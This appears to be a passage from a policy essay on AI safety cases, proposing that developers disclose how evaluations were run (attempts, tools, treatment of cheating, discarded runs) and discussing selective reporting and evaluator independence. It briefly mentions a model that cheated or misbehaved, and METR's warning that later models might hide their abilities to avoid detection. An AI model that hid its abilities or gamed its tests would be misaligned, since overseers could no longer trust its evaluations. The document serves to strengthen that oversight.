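A standard could require every safety case to state how the developer produced its evidence, without telling developers how to test. Developer A could still make a single attempt at each task, but it would have to say so next to the result.

The examples above show which facts a reader would need. SACM already has classes for information about evidence, so developers could record these facts in a common format.

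| What the developer discloses | Why the reader needs it | Possible SACM class |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and the safeguards in use | A model may score zero because it refuses the tasks | Artifact |
| Number and source of the tasks | The 5.8% limit applies only to tasks of the same kind | Artifact |
| Attempts per task, and the rule for a success | This separates A's zero from B's | Property |
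| Tools, harness and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% | Technique |
| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Technique |
| All runs of the test, with dates | The developer may have repeated the test until it liked the result | Activity |
| Faulty or discarded runs, with reasons | Leaving out data widened METR's uncertainty | Event |
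| Who ran the test and who could block publication | An evaluator may depend on the developer | Participant |
| Location of the full records, and who may see them | Someone else may need to check the result | Resource |

SACM leaves these records optional, so a separate rule would have to make them compulsory. Software could then reject a safety case that cited a test without giving the number of attempts. STREAM's criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks cover many of the same facts, and the EU code requires several of them in Model Reports. Linking these facts to the argument would let readers see the difference between A and B when they check a claim. In SACM, a reader could start at the claim that the model can't solve hacking tasks, follow the link to the test report and find "attempts per task: 1".

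A developer that found a better way to elicit a model's abilities could use it immediately and describe it under "Technique", but readers would need enough expertise to tell that it was better.

Disclosing test conditions would probably influence developers even if no rule prescribed how to test. A company that had to publish "one attempt, no tools" next to its competitor's "ten attempts, command line" might test more thoroughly. Disclosure would also help a company that tested thoroughly and found problems. If B's model solved three of 50 tasks and A's solved none, readers could see from the test conditions that A's model might have solved as many in B's test.

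But knowing the conditions doesn't always let a reader rank the evidence. Ranking is easy here because B's test is at least as demanding as A's in every respect. If A had instead made ten attempts without tools and B one attempt with them, a reader would know how the tests differed but not which was harder to pass. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that tools can matter more than effort, because the model scored 96.7% with the better harness and no reasoning effort, and only 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The same may not hold for hacking tasks. To find out, the developers would have to run each other's tests or agree on a common one.

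Some details are also dangerous to publish. An exact description of how testers got a model to explain a step in making a pathogen could help someone repeat it. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect public safety, security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A disclosure rule could work the same way. The number of attempts, the type of tools and the treatment of cheating would seldom need redacting, since they show how hard the testers tried but not what worked.

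### What an outsider still has to check

Every field in a safety case could be accurate and the result still misleading, because readers can't see what the developer left out. Suppose A's model really has a 5% chance of solving each task, so that a single run of 50 attempts has only an 8% chance of producing a zero. If A ran the whole test 20 times, it would have an 80% chance of getting at least one zero:

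```
1 − (1 − 0.95^50)^20 = 0.80
```

A could then report that run and omit the other 19. The rule would require A to list all 20, but only someone with access to A's computer records could tell whether it had. Alternatively, developers could register each test with an outside body before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that others could notice a missing result.

Outsiders can also check whether the testers were competent. "Ten attempts with a command line" may describe tests run by an expert or by someone who set up the tools badly. The random samples in the EU code help because the AI Office can see what the model did and ask for more samples. If the model kept typing a command that didn't exist in the test environment, its failure is weak evidence that it can't hack. An outside team could go further by running its own tests to see whether the model scores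 higher.

Safety claims are harder to check when a model hides its abilities or intentions. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that the company would notice more serious problems too. But it warned that if later models seemed to behave much better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't rule this out with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The developer's own disclosures couldn't rule it out either, because they would omit any misbehaviour the developer had failed to notice.

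The terms of an outside evaluation can also limit its independence. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But it points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

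The EU code has stricter terms for independent evaluators who test a model after its release. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or be under its control, and the company normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A safety case that cites an outside evaluation should show which terms applied. A Participant record that lists only "METR" would leave out that the developer had to approve the report.
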